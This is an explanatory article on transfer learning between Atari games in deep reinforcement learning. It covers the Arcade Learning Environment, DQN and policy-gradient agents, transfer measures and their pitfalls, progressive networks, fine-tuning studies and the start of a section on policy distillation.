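# Transfer between Atari games in deep reinforcement learning: what carries over and why most attempts gain little

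## Atari games as a test of transfer, and how transfer is measured

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent does this by adjusting the weights of a neural network. Such agents usually begin each new task with random weights and need an enormous amount of practice. Transfer learning aims to reduce that practice by reusing what an agent learned on an earlier task. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, trace the idea to psychological research going back to 1901.

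Since 2015, researchers have tested transfer on video games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. An agent first learns a source game, and researchers then test whether this helps it on a target game. They usually compare it with an agent trained from scratch, which learns the target game from random initial weights. Transfer is positive if the agent with earlier experience learns the target game better than the agent trained from scratch, and negative if it learns worse.

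### The Arcade Learning Environment

Nearly all of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013. It wraps an emulator of the Atari console so that a program can read the screen, move the joystick and receive the score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons for using it: the games vary a great deal, people find them challenging, and no AI researcher designed them. The last reason is particularly important for transfer, because nobody built Pong and Breakout so that a network trained on one would contain useful parts for the other.

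The console produces 60 frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels in up to 128 colours, but agents get a reduced version. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) converted each frame to greyscale, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and gave the network the last four frames as a stack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the stack is needed because a single frame does not show a ball's direction or speed. Most later pipelines also merge pairs of successive frames, because the console could draw an object only on every other frame and rely on the slow glow of an old television to hide the gap.

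This recipe has hardly changed. The agents in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still take an input of 84 by 84 by 4, with an extra step for Venture because ordinary shrinking would smooth away the dot that represents the player. A shared input format makes transfer easy to attempt. In *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks* (2021), Sabatelli and Geurts could move a network from game to game by replacing only its last layer, which outputs a number for each action.

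The available actions and their effects differ between games. The joystick has eight directions and one button, which gives 18 possible actions: do nothing, press the button, push in one of eight directions, or push and press together. By default, most games offer only the actions that have some effect in them, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation of the environment, so the same network output can stand for different joystick moves in two games. Even the same move can have different uses. A Pong paddle moves up and down, while a Breakout paddle moves left and right. When Sobol, Wolf and Taigman (2018) translated the frames of one game into those of another in *Visual Analogies between Atari Games for Studying Transfer Learning in RL*, they therefore had to specify by hand which actions matched.

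The reward is the change in the game's score. Because some games award single points and others award hundreds, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward during training with +1 and every negative one with −1. This let them use the same learning rate for all games. However, the agent then received the same reward for large and small gains, so it was trained to maximise something slightly different from the score on which they later judged it.

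Papers measure training time in different units, so a reader can misjudge the length of an experiment by a factor of four. The usual set-up repeats each chosen action for four frames, so one agent step, or decision, covers four frames of the game. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the longest permitted game is 27,000 agent steps, which is 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. The customary training run of 200 million frames is 50 million decisions, or about 38 days of continuous play. Some papers count frames and call them environment steps, while others count decisions. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) describes training agents for up to 160 million environment steps but reports the results on a scale that ends at 40 million.

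Whether a game includes randomness also affects what an agent can learn. The console had no source of randomness, so the same sequence of moves always produces the same game. Machado and colleagues exploited this with a program called the Brute, which searches for good sequences of moves and follows the best one found so far. It averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, while a standard deep learning agent averaged 673. They then added sticky actions, which give the environment a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. The Brute dropped to 148 points, while the learning agent scored 687, about the same as before. A memorised sequence of moves is useless in a different game, so an agent that has learned by rote should have little to transfer. Transfer studies differ on this setting. Sobol and colleagues used deterministic games, while *Probing Transfer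 in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) used sticky actions with variants of single games.

### How the agents learn

Two families of agent appear throughout the literature. Value-based agents learn how good each action is and use those estimates to choose what to do. Policy-gradient agents directly adjust the policy, which is the rule for choosing actions.

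The standard value-based agent is the deep Q-network, or DQN, of Mnih and colleagues. Its network takes the stack of four frames and outputs one number per action, written Q(s, a): the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest number, and occasionally it takes a random one. Training pulls each estimate towards a target,

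y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ the situation that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The network thus learns from its own later estimates. Successive frames are nearly identical and would make poor training data in order, so the agent stores its experience in a memory of the last million frames and trains on random samples from it. A 2015 version of DQN added a second copy of the network, updated less often, to compute the targets and keep them from shifting too quickly.

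*Rainbow* (2017) combined six modifications to DQN in one agent, which beat its predecessors on 57 Atari games. *Unraveling the Rainbow* (2025) briefly explains most of them. The first uses separate networks to choose the next action and to estimate its value, which corrects a tendency to overestimate the value of actions. The second replays surprising experiences more often. The third predicts the distribution of future rewards instead of their average, and the fourth counts several rewards before relying on an estimate of the rest. The fifth splits the network's final layers into two streams, and the sixth adds adjustable noise to the network's weights to encourage exploration.

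*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. Its network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the future reward from the current situation. Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the estimate and less probable if it turns out worse. Many copies of the agent play at once, which makes the experience varied enough that A3C needs no stored memory of past play, and it runs on an ordinary multi-core processor. Rusu and colleagues (2016) and Sobol and colleagues both chose A3C because they had many experiments to run. Sobol and colleagues acknowledged that Rainbow and other successors of DQN might need less play to learn.

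PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is a later policy-gradient method designed to avoid overly large policy changes. It compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy from just before the current round of updates, and removes any incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Because the comparison policy is updated each round, over a long run PPO can drift as far as any other method from the agent's initial policy, including anything learned on a source game.

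### Why researchers expected transfer

Thirty-eight days of play per game is a lot, especially since many Atari games resemble one another. Machado and colleagues pair Space Invaders with Demon Attack. In both, the player controls a craft at the bottom of the screen and shoots at enemies approaching from above. An agent that has mastered one has presumably learned to find its own craft, track the enemies, line up shots and dodge, so relearning this from random weights seems wasteful. They also describe a more ambitious aim of carrying over general experience of video games, such as the knowledge that walking off the edge of the screen often brings up a new screen.

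Machado and colleagues warn that transfer can be negative, depending on how similar the tasks are, as Taylor and Stone had already shown. They saw no clear way to deal with this in Atari, but write that an algorithm would ideally work out for itself which earlier games help. They also criticize existing methods for transferring a whole neural network at once, which mixes what an agent has learned about seeing the screen with what it has learned about acting.

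The warning has a general basis, at least for value-based agents. Rusu and colleagues (2022) point out that a value function depends on every aspect of a game, because it adds up rewards along whatever sequence of situations the game produces. If one event gives a different reward, the correct value changes for every earlier situation that could lead to it. Two games can therefore look alike and call for similar moves while their correct values differ nearly everywhere.

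*Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation* (2018) tested transfer with the pair Space Invaders and Demon Attack, as well as with Pong and Breakout. Simply reusing a trained network often made the target game slower to learn than starting from scratch, and for some of the look-alike pairs even the paper's improved methods gave no obvious gain. The paper's explanation is that the games differ too much for the resemblance to help.

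### The measures

Whether an experiment counts as a success depends on what the experimenter measures. All the common measures start from the learning curve, a plot of the agent's score on the target game against the amount of training on that game. Four recur:

- The zero-shot score, also called the jumpstart, is the score on the target game before any training on it.
- The time to a given score is the number of steps the agent needs to reach some chosen level.
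- The area under the learning curve is, in effect, the average score during training multiplied by the length of training.
- The final score is the level at the end of the run, or after learning has levelled off.

Rusu and colleagues' 2016 transfer score is the area under the learning curve with transfer, as a percentage of the area when training from scratch. A score of 100% means that earlier experience made no difference.

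Suppose an agent trained from scratch improves in a straight line from 0 to 100 points over 10 million steps, then stays at 100 until step 20 million. With transfer, the agent also starts at 0 but reaches 100 after 5 million steps. In points times millions of steps, the area under the first agent's learning curve is 500 during the climb and 1,000 afterwards. For the second agent, the areas are 250 and 1,500.

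| Measure | From scratch | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot score | 0 | 0 |
| Steps to reach 100 points | 10 million | 5 million |
| Area over 20 million steps | 1,500 | 1,750 |
| Final score | 100 | 100 |

The transfer score is 1,750 / 1,500, or 117%. Transfer doubled the speed of learning, measured by the time to reach a given score, but did not change the final score. The transfer score also depends on when the experimenter stops training. If both runs ended at 10 million steps, the areas would be 500 and 750 and the transfer score would be 150%. At 40 million steps it would be 107%, even though both agents learned in the same way as before. Taylor and Stone recommend such ratios mainly when both agents end at the same level or the task has a natural time limit.

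None of these figures includes the steps spent on the source game. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call this the weak transfer setting and contrast it with a strong setting that counts source training. If the agent in the example had first spent 20 million steps on its source game, it would have needed 25 million steps in all to reach 100 points, against 10 million from scratch. At a saving of 5 million steps per target game, it would take four target games to make up for the source training. Leaving out source training is reasonable if a trained network already exists, and Taylor and Stone found that most of the transfer methods they surveyed left it out. However, a score above 100% is then no evidence of an overall saving. A measure proposed in *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) accounts for the source task through final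 performance on it, not through the number of steps spent training on it.

Papers also define "transfer ratio" differently. Taylor and Stone's formula subtracts the from-scratch area before dividing, which gives 0.17 in the example. *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term for the plain ratio of areas, which is 1.17 here. The survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it for the ratio of final performances, which would be exactly 1.

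### The dispute over area under the curve

Sobol and colleagues object to how the 2016 experiments were scored. They argue that an area measure is high even when the agent only does somewhat better early in training and ends no better than it would have from scratch. To illustrate this, they plot their own Pong results as both the current reward and the average over all training so far. They say their methods would mostly seem to beat the baseline if judged by the average, though they concluded that most of them did not help. The worked example also shows this effect, with running averages of 87.5 and 75 at 20 million steps, although the two agents have been playing equally well for half the run.

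A transferred agent that climbs to 90 points in 2 million steps and never improves again would end up weaker than the agent trained from scratch. Yet its area over 20 million steps would be 1,710, for a transfer score of 114%, almost as good as in the example. Such a curve is plausible. Rusu and colleagues suggested in 2016 that features from a source game might quickly lead an agent to a mediocre solution and leave it there.

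Early performance is also worth measuring, because transfer is supposed to shorten early learning. Taylor and Stone note that in many settings the number of samples matters most, and what an agent would achieve with unlimited practice is irrelevant. The final score can also miss useful transfer. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so if an agent trained from scratch learns to win every game 21 to 0, transfer can't raise the final score.

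Sobol and colleagues used a three-level scale instead of the area under the learning curve, and they admit that the scale is subjective. Methods get the top rating if they end with a higher reward or reach the final reward level in fewer games. They get the middle rating if they need less training to reach almost every score along the way, and the lowest if they take an early lead and lose it. Like the area, this scale rewards speed. The two camps disagree mostly about early leads that disappear, which readers can't distinguish from lasting gains by an area score unless they also see the learning curve.

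Machado and colleagues criticize area for a different reason, which is that it hides instability. In Centipede, one of their agents reached a high score early and then collapsed, but by area it looked much better than a steadier DQN. They recommend reporting the average score of recent games at several points in training, and their own benchmark uses 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. This seems better for transfer, since it shows both an early advantage and whether it lasts. Relying on any single number is risky. For example, one experiment in *Visual Transfer between Atari Games* had no zero-shot benefit but an area ratio of 1.56.

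### Negative scores and small samples

Ratios of areas are meaningful only when the areas are positive, and in some games they are not. The score in Pong is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to +21, and an agent stays near the bottom for a long time early in training. Suppose the agents in the worked example climb from −21 to +21, with the agent trained from scratch taking 10 million steps and the transferred agent taking 5 million. If the runs stop at 8 million steps, the from-scratch agent has an area of −33.6 and the transferred agent has 63. The transfer score is then −188% and Taylor and Stone's version of the ratio is −2.9, even though the transferred agent learned twice as fast. At 10 million steps the from-scratch area is exactly zero, so both ratios are undefined.

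Sabatelli and Geurts used Taylor and Stone's formula, which cannot give a value below −1 if the areas under both learning curves are positive. They report −3.083 for an agent moved from Fishing Derby to Pong, and several other entries for Pong are also below −1. They count these as negative transfer. That may be correct, but a value below −1 shows only that the two areas have opposite signs, not which agent did better.

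A simple fix is to measure scores from the level of random play. The usual human-normalised score, set out in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, is 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random). Subtracting the random score moves the starting point to about zero. If random play scores −21, the Pong example over 20 million steps gives a ratio of 117% with the subtraction, the same as in the original example, and 150% without it.

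The other weakness is the small number of runs. Two agents with identical settings but different random seeds, the numbers that fix their initial weights and random choices, can end with very different scores. Machado and colleagues trained DQN five times on each game, and in Space Invaders it averaged 824 points after 200 million frames with a standard deviation of 335, about 41% of the average. With three runs on each side, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of around a third of the score, so a 17% gain could not be distinguished from chance. Areas probably vary less than final scores because they average over the whole of training, but a gain of that size could still be hard to detect.

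Transfer studies often have no more runs than that. Sobol and colleagues averaged three runs. The 2022 study by Rusu and colleagues used two seeds for each setting and reported the best three agents from its search over settings. The 2016 study ran 25 jobs with different seeds and settings and averaged the top three, which measures how well a method does with good tuning and lucky seeds. The original DQN results, which much of the field used for comparison, came from a single run.

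## Reusing the layers of a network trained on another game

The most direct way to transfer is to start the target game with a network that has already learned another game. This is plausible because the layers do roughly different jobs. The first layers are convolutional and slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, which shows where a pattern such as an edge or a moving dot occurs on the screen. A fully connected layer then combines the feature maps into a few hundred numbers, and the output layer turns those into action values or probabilities. A detector for moving dots might be useful in many games, whereas the output layer is specific to the actions and rewards of one game.

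The option that needs the least computation is to freeze the trained layers, so that their weights no longer change, and train only a new output layer on the target game. This is common in image recognition. But if the frozen layers give the same numbers for two screens that need different moves, no output layer can distinguish those screens. Full fine-tuning adjusts every layer during training on the target game. This can replace useless features, but it also overwrites the network that played the source game. Because the new output layer starts with random weights, its early errors change the layers below it, including features worth keeping.

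Rusu and colleagues introduced progressive networks in 2016 to avoid both problems. The trained network stays frozen, and a new network can use its features as input.

### How a progressive network works

Each network in the arrangement is called a column. Column 1 learns the first game. The experimenter then freezes its weights and adds column 2, which starts with random weights. Both columns receive the frames of the target game. Each layer of column 2 takes input from the layer below it and, through a lateral connection, from the layer at that same lower level in column 1. For a third game, the experimenter adds a third column with lateral connections from both earlier ones.

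The output of layer i in column k is

h(i, k) = f( W(i, k) h(i−1, k) + Σ U(i, k, j) h(i−1, j) ),

where the sum runs over all earlier columns j < k. W contains the column's ordinary weights, U contains the weights of the lateral connections, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Training on game k changes only the W and U of column k. If it drives U to zero, the column becomes an ordinary network learning from scratch. If it leaves the column's own early features unused, the column works entirely with old ones. Each layer can end up anywhere between these extremes. Nothing flows back into column 1, so the agent can still play the source game exactly as before.

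In practice, Rusu and colleagues replaced each plain lateral connection with a small network called an adapter. It changes the lateral term to

U(i, k) f( V(i, k) α h(i−1, <k) ),

where h(i−1, <k) is a list of the features from all earlier columns, α is a learned scale, and V is a layer of weights that compresses the list. The scale is there because columns trained on different games can produce numbers of very different sizes. Compression limits the number of connections, but the total number of weights still grows roughly with the square of the number of games. The agent also needs to know which game it is playing, in order to use the right column.

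### Three source games and twelve targets

Rusu and colleagues trained A3C agents on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest and tested transfer to twelve randomly chosen games: Boxing, Krull, Gopher, Wizard of Wor, Alien, Hero, Centipede, Star Gunner, Asterix, Robotank, James Bond and Road Runner. Each column had three convolutional layers with 12 feature maps each and a fully connected layer of 256 units. They also tested the methods on altered versions of Pong, where they could be sure the games had something in common. The table gives the transfer scores in percent, based on the best three of 25 runs for each method.

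| Method | Atari mean | Atari median | Altered Pong mean | Altered Pong median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Frozen features, new output layer | 41 | 21 | 35 | 7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 133 | 110 | 181 | 160 |
| Progressive, frozen random column | 96 | 95 | 134 | 131 |
| Progressive, one source game | 132 | 112 | 209 | 169 |
| Progressive, two source games | 140 | 111 | 222 | 183 |
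| Progressive, three source games | 141 | 116 | – | – |

Reusing frozen layers worked far worse than training from scratch, even between versions of Pong. Fine-tuning and progressive networks both helped on average, but the Atari medians are much lower than the means, so a few large gains account for much of the average. A typical gain was between 10% and 16%.

Progressive networks and fine-tuning perform almost equally well on Atari when there is only one source game. Rusu and colleagues write that progressive networks with additional columns "convincingly outperform" fine-tuning, but those networks had learned two or three source games and the fine-tuned ones only one. A fairer comparison would use a single network fine-tuned on Seaquest, River Raid and Pong in turn before the target game.

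Progressive networks gave positive transfer on eight of the twelve target games and negative transfer on two, while fine-tuning gave positive transfer on five. A difference of three games out of twelve could easily be due to chance. Still, individual cases show progressive networks working as intended. Moving from Seaquest to Gopher, two quite different games, hurt the fine-tuned network but not the progressive one. In Boxing, adding River Raid and Pong columns to a Seaquest column raised the score considerably.

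### What the random column controls for

A progressive network with two columns is larger than the network trained from scratch, and its new column receives more inputs, so it might learn faster for those reasons alone. To check, Rusu and colleagues gave the first column random weights, froze it, and trained the second column as usual. On Atari this network scored 96%, so the extra size did not help, and the 132% with a trained first column must come from what that column learned on the source game. On the altered Pong games the network with the random column scored 134%, so about a third of the 109-point gain from a trained column would have appeared there without any source game.

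A column with random weights still contains usable information. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) discusses PPO agents whose convolutional layers keep their random weights while the layers above them learn. In Norton's earlier experiments, five such agents finished with Pong scores between +16 and +20, although they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with trained convolutional layers to reach an average score of zero.

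Some of that delay came from the size of the random layers' outputs rather than from missing information. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so random layers turn it into numbers that are far from zero and hardly vary. Most units in the next layer then output zero for almost every screen, and a unit that always outputs zero can't learn. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every frame, between 59 and 63 of that layer's 64 units stayed active, compared with 3 to 6 before. The agents then reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, whereas none had reached it in 50 million steps without the subtraction. In Breakout, agents with random layers still did much worse than agents with trained convolutional layers after the same change.

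A random column may therefore perform badly partly because its outputs are hard to learn from. The adapters' learned scale and the new column's trained layers probably reduced this problem in the 2016 experiment, but the difference between 96% and 132% could still overstate the value of training on the source game. Norton's results also suggest that the 41% for frozen features may partly reflect how few layers could be trained. Random features supported expert play in Pong when several layers above them could learn, while Rusu and colleagues' frozen networks had only an output layer to train.

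### The effect of choosing the best runs

Averaging the best three of 25 runs favours methods whose results vary a lot. Suppose two methods each average 100 points over all runs, with standard deviations of 10 and 30. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best three of 25 will average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The reported scores would then be about 116 and 148, giving a transfer score of about 127% even though the two methods do equally well on average.

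The 25 runs also differed in their settings. Rusu and colleagues drew from 18 combinations of three learning rates, three strengths of a bonus for varied actions, and two limits on the size of each update. Progressive networks also had three possible starting values for the adapter scale, which raised the number of combinations to 54. A larger search can turn up a better best run, but 25 draws cover a smaller share of it. The random column had the same extra setting and went through the same selection, so its 96% is a better reference point than the single network's 100%, at least if the two kinds of progressive network vary by similar amounts.

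### Later tests of progressive networks

Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024), in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, retested progressive networks with PPO and ten random seeds. Their tasks were ten modes of Space Invaders and seven of Freeway, learned in sequence for one million steps each. They measured forward transfer as (A − B) / (1 − B), where A and B are the average success rates during training with and without earlier experience. A value of 0 means no benefit, and 1 means perfect play from the first step. Progressive networks scored 0.10 on Space Invaders and 0.30 on Freeway, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.73 and 0.64.

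This difference is much larger than in the 2016 experiment and in the opposite direction, probably because of the tasks. When the next task is another mode of the same game, a fine-tuned network starts with most of the policy it needs, whereas a new column has only a million steps to learn one from random weights. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that fine-tuning transferred well between Space Invaders tasks, and suggests their similar dynamics and objectives as a reason.

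An experiment with simulated robot arms casts some doubt on whether a new column can ignore old features that don't help, as the design intends. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained agents on three tasks in turn, using a relative of progressive networks in which a learning network reads stored features through an adapter. Even when they reset the learning network and the adapter to random weights before each task, the agent struggled with the second task, which agents trained from scratch learned easily. When they reset the network and removed the adapter, the agent learned the task. Access to old features was apparently enough to cause negative transfer. The robot tasks are very different from Atari games, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem occurs in Atari games.

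### Measuring which features a network uses

Because a progressive network keeps its old features intact, researchers can measure how much the final player depends on them. Rusu and colleagues did this with a quantity they call Average Fisher Sensitivity, or AFS. They first calculate how strongly a small change in a feature would alter the probabilities of the agent's actions:

F(i, k, m) = E[ ( ∂ log π(a|s) / ∂ĥ(i, k, m) )² ].

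Here ĥ(i, k, m) is the output of feature m in layer i of column k, rescaled so that features with large and small values are comparable. π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and E is the average over the situations and actions that occur when the trained agent plays the target game. The score is a column's share of the total:

AFS(i, k, m) = F(i, k, m) / Σ F(i, k′, m),

with the sum running over all columns k′. If F is 3 in the old column and 1 in the new one, the old column's share is 75%. Adding up the scores of all features in a layer shows how much that layer of the column matters.

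As printed, the formula compares feature 5 in one column with feature 5 in another, although the numbering is arbitrary. Rusu and colleagues avoided this problem with a slower check, in which they added random noise to a whole layer of one column and measured how much noise it took to halve the game score. On the altered Pong games, this gave much the same results as AFS.

The alterations to Pong included a black or white background, fixed noise over the image, shrinking the image to 75% of its size, and flipping it horizontally or vertically. When switched from normal Pong to the horizontally flipped version, the network reused both of its convolutional layers and largely relearned the fully connected one. This makes sense because a convolutional filter that detects the ball can do so anywhere on the screen, while the fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, and a flip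 puts the paddle and ball in the wrong places for those weights.

When the image was shrunk, by contrast, the network kept its lowest-level features but learned new ones in the second convolutional layer. Only one of the eight first-layer filters in a Pong network mattered much, and the networks for flipped and shrunken Pong used the same one. That filter seems to have been enough to find both the paddle and the moving ball.

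Transfer between clean and noisy Pong was asymmetric. A network trained on clean Pong had to learn some new low-level features for noisy Pong, presumably because its old filter did not work well on noisy images. When a network moved from noisy to clean Pong, all of its visual features transferred.

### Why heavy reuse went with poor transfer

For the full games, Rusu and colleagues compared AFS with transfer scores in 72 three-column networks, one for each ordered pair of source games and each target. Transfer was worst in networks that depended completely on the old columns' convolutional layers and had learned no new visual features, and best in networks that combined old features with new ones. Networks that relied almost entirely on new features fell in between, as one would expect if they were more or less learning from scratch.

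Rusu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the networks that reused the most gained the least. The old features may lead training quickly into a poor local optimum, a mediocre solution that small changes to the weights can't improve. Or the features may be good enough for a passable policy, and the agent then explores too little, no longer trying the actions that would lead it to a better one.

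An experiment missing from the paper could distinguish these explanations. An agent that relies on old features could also learn from recordings of an expert playing the target game, so that it no longer needs to explore. It should then recover if exploration was the problem and stay stuck if it was in a poor local optimum. The search over settings included the bonus for varied actions, so the best runs already had the most suitable of three exploration levels. This is only weak evidence against the exploration explanation, because such a bonus just makes actions more random and may not lead an agent to a distant reward.

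Heavy reuse could also be a result of poor learning rather than its cause. AFS describes a network at the end of training, so it doesn't show which came first. If learning in the new column failed for an unrelated reason, such as an unlucky seed, the column would have few useful features of its own and the network would depend on the old ones.

### Moving two layers or four

Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, trained Rainbow agents on Berzerk, Krull and River Raid until each matched the best reported performance. They then copied the first two or the first four of a network's five layers into a new agent, set the remaining layers to random weights, and trained the agent with the copied layers either frozen or free to change. They tested every combination of source and target game three times, including transfer from a game to itself.

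The results depended mostly on the target game:

- On Berzerk, copied layers never helped. An agent with four frozen layers from a successful Berzerk player, which had only an output layer left to learn, was no faster than an agent trained from scratch.
- On Krull, fine-tuning helped a great deal with every source. When they copied two layers, those from Berzerk worked even better than those from Krull itself.
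- On River Raid, frozen layers always hurt. With four frozen layers no agent learned a useful policy, even if the layers came from River Raid.

Transfer from River Raid to River Raid is a useful control because the source player already had a good output layer for those four frozen layers. The new agent did not find one. So frozen features that fail on a different game may still contain everything the agent needs. Tyo and Lipton interpret the Berzerk result similarly, concluding that the game is hard because the agent has trouble learning what to do rather than learning to interpret the screen.

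Fine-tuning the copied layers was generally safer than freezing them. Tyo and Lipton count negative transfer in all six River Raid agents with frozen layers but in only two of the six with fine-tuned layers. That count is hard to reconcile with their statement that the agent trained from scratch learned faster and finished higher than all of the River Raid agents with copied layers.

Layers from Berzerk helped on Krull, but layers from Krull did not help on Berzerk. Tyo and Lipton suggest that transfer may work better from a simple game to a complex one than in reverse, but they warn that three games are too few to settle this.

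### Fine-tuning across ten games

Sabatelli and Geurts tested many more pairs and reached a more negative conclusion. For each of two relatives of DQN, DQV and DDQN, they took ten networks, each trained on a different game, and fine-tuned each network on the other nine games. With DQV, 28 of the 90 pairs had a positive area ratio. With DDQN, 35 did, but only seven of those ratios were above 0.1, and three of the seven were for Pong, where negative scores make the ratio unreliable. Asymmetry was common here too. With DQV, transfer from Boxing to Fishing Derby gave a ratio of 0.55, while the reverse direction gave −0.89. Fishing Derby gained from every source under DQV but showed no gain on average under DDQN. Its scores can also be negative, so the signs of its ratios are unreliable too.

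*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026), a smaller study of DQN and PPO, also reports transfer that helped in only one direction. Its DQN agent scored 5.45 in Breakout after training first on Space Invaders, compared with 4.15 from scratch, but training on Breakout first made no difference in Space Invaders.

To find out why fine-tuning so often failed, Sabatelli and Geurts used Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball on a 21 by 21 grid. They made four versions: one with a normal paddle, one with a smaller paddle, one with a cluttered image and one with a mirrored image. Fine-tuning a DQN network from one version to another never gave a positive ratio in any of the 12 pairs. They then gave each network a new output layer and transferred it to the version it had already learned. The agent recovered almost immediately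 in every version when they trained only the new layer, but it ended below the level of an agent trained from scratch when they fine-tuned the whole network.

Freezing beat fine-tuning in Catch, the opposite of what Rusu and colleagues and Tyo and Lipton found. One likely reason is that the frozen features in the self-transfer test were exactly right for the target, whereas features from another game usually are not. This doesn't explain why frozen layers trained on River Raid failed on that same game, but River Raid is much harder and the agent was different.

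Sabatelli and Geurts think fine-tuning fails because the output layer and the layers below it must develop together. In their view, a random output layer pushes highly specialised features in the wrong direction before it has learned to use them. To test this, they put a trained output layer on lower layers that fine-tuning had damaged. The score rose, fell, and then rose steadily, which they interpret as the two parts adapting to each other. The result is suggestive, but other kinds of damage to the lower layers could produce a similar curve.

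They also dispute the idea that transfer works from simple games to complex ones. In Catch, moving from the plain version to the cluttered one gave a ratio of −0.49. Their last experiment, however, fits the idea rather well. It used a version that gives a reward only after five catches in a row, which an agent could not learn at all from scratch but could learn after training on plain Catch. Transfer may be most useful when the target game gives rewards too rarely for an untrained agent to find any, whatever the quality of the transferred features.

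Other attempts at fine-tuning also had mixed results. Actor-Mimic, which first combines several trained players in one network, sped up learning on some new games but not others.

### A more positive result from copying every weight

One of the more favourable results for plain weight reuse comes from Matic's *Outperforming the Baseline*, a 2025 bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen. Matic used PQN, a method related to DQN that plays many copies of a game at once and doesn't need a memory of past play or a second network to compute targets. Matic copied all the weights from the source game, replacing the output layer only if the number of actions differed, and trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds. The transfers were in both directions between Pong and Breakout and between Space Invaders and Demon Attack, and in one direction from Pong to Wizard of Wor. The table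 shows average training scores with standard errors.

| Target (source) | 2 million steps, from scratch | 2 million steps, with transfer | 10 million steps, from scratch | 10 million steps, with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (Breakout) | 14.5 ± 2.8 | 19.5 ± 0.6 | 20.8 ± 0.1 | 20.8 ± 0.1 |
| Breakout (Pong) | 46 ± 3 | 112 ± 23 | 290 ± 10 | 332 ± 8 |
| Space Invaders (Demon Attack) | 461 ± 17 | 560 ± 13 | 1,090 ± 67 | 1,532 ± 115 |
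| Demon Attack (Space Invaders) | 846 ± 50 | 1,858 ± 212 | 12,048 ± 553 | 13,094 ± 845 |
| Wizard of Wor (Pong) | 907 ± 28 | 1,640 ± 188 | 3,425 ± 443 | 4,364 ± 330 |

Most of the early gains are several times larger than their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. By the end of training, the advantages in Demon Attack and Wizard of Wor are too small to distinguish from chance. Separate test games, in which the agent always chose the action it rated highest, gave much noisier results. In the Demon Attack tests, the transferred agent finished at 12,334 ± 4,623 and the agent trained from scratch at 12,842 ± 2,044. Most of the agents were still improving when training stopped at 10 million steps, so the final scores don't show which would have ended up higher with more training.

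Matic attributes the success partly to visual and mechanical similarities between the games. The Wizard of Wor result doesn't fit this explanation well. Matic chose that pair because the games differ, but the gain after 2 million steps was 81%, compared with 21.6% for Space Invaders after training on the similar-looking Demon Attack. Matic also suggests that PQN transfers well because it has no replay buffer or target network, but didn't test this by adding them back.

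A benefit that doesn't depend on how similar the games are may have little to do with knowledge of the source game. Training might just leave the weights at sizes that make further learning easier. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer before copying them would test this, since it keeps their sizes but destroys the features. Without such a control, results from five pairs of games and one learning method show that copying weights can speed up early learning in Atari games, but not that the agent used anything it had learned about Pong or Demon Attack.

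## Distilling trained players into one network

A network fine-tuned from a single source game starts with features that suit that game but may not suit the target. A network that already plays many games might be a better starting point, because its features have to work in all of them. Progressive networks retain what they learned from earlier games but grow with each new one. Policy distillation instead trains one network of fixed size to imitate several trained players.

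Two groups published the method at about the same time. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) used it to shrink networks and to combine several players in one. *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) also tested whether the combined network learns a new game faster. This needs a separate test because a network could play eight games well and still learn a ninth no faster.

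### How policy distillation works

The method has four steps:

1. Train a separate DQN on each source game. These networks are the experts, or teachers.
2. Play the source games and record each expert's value Q(s, a) for every action in every situation.
3. Turn the values into probabilities with a softmax, p(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), where the sum runs over all actions b available in the game.
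4. Train one new network, the student, to output the same probabilities, alternating between the games.

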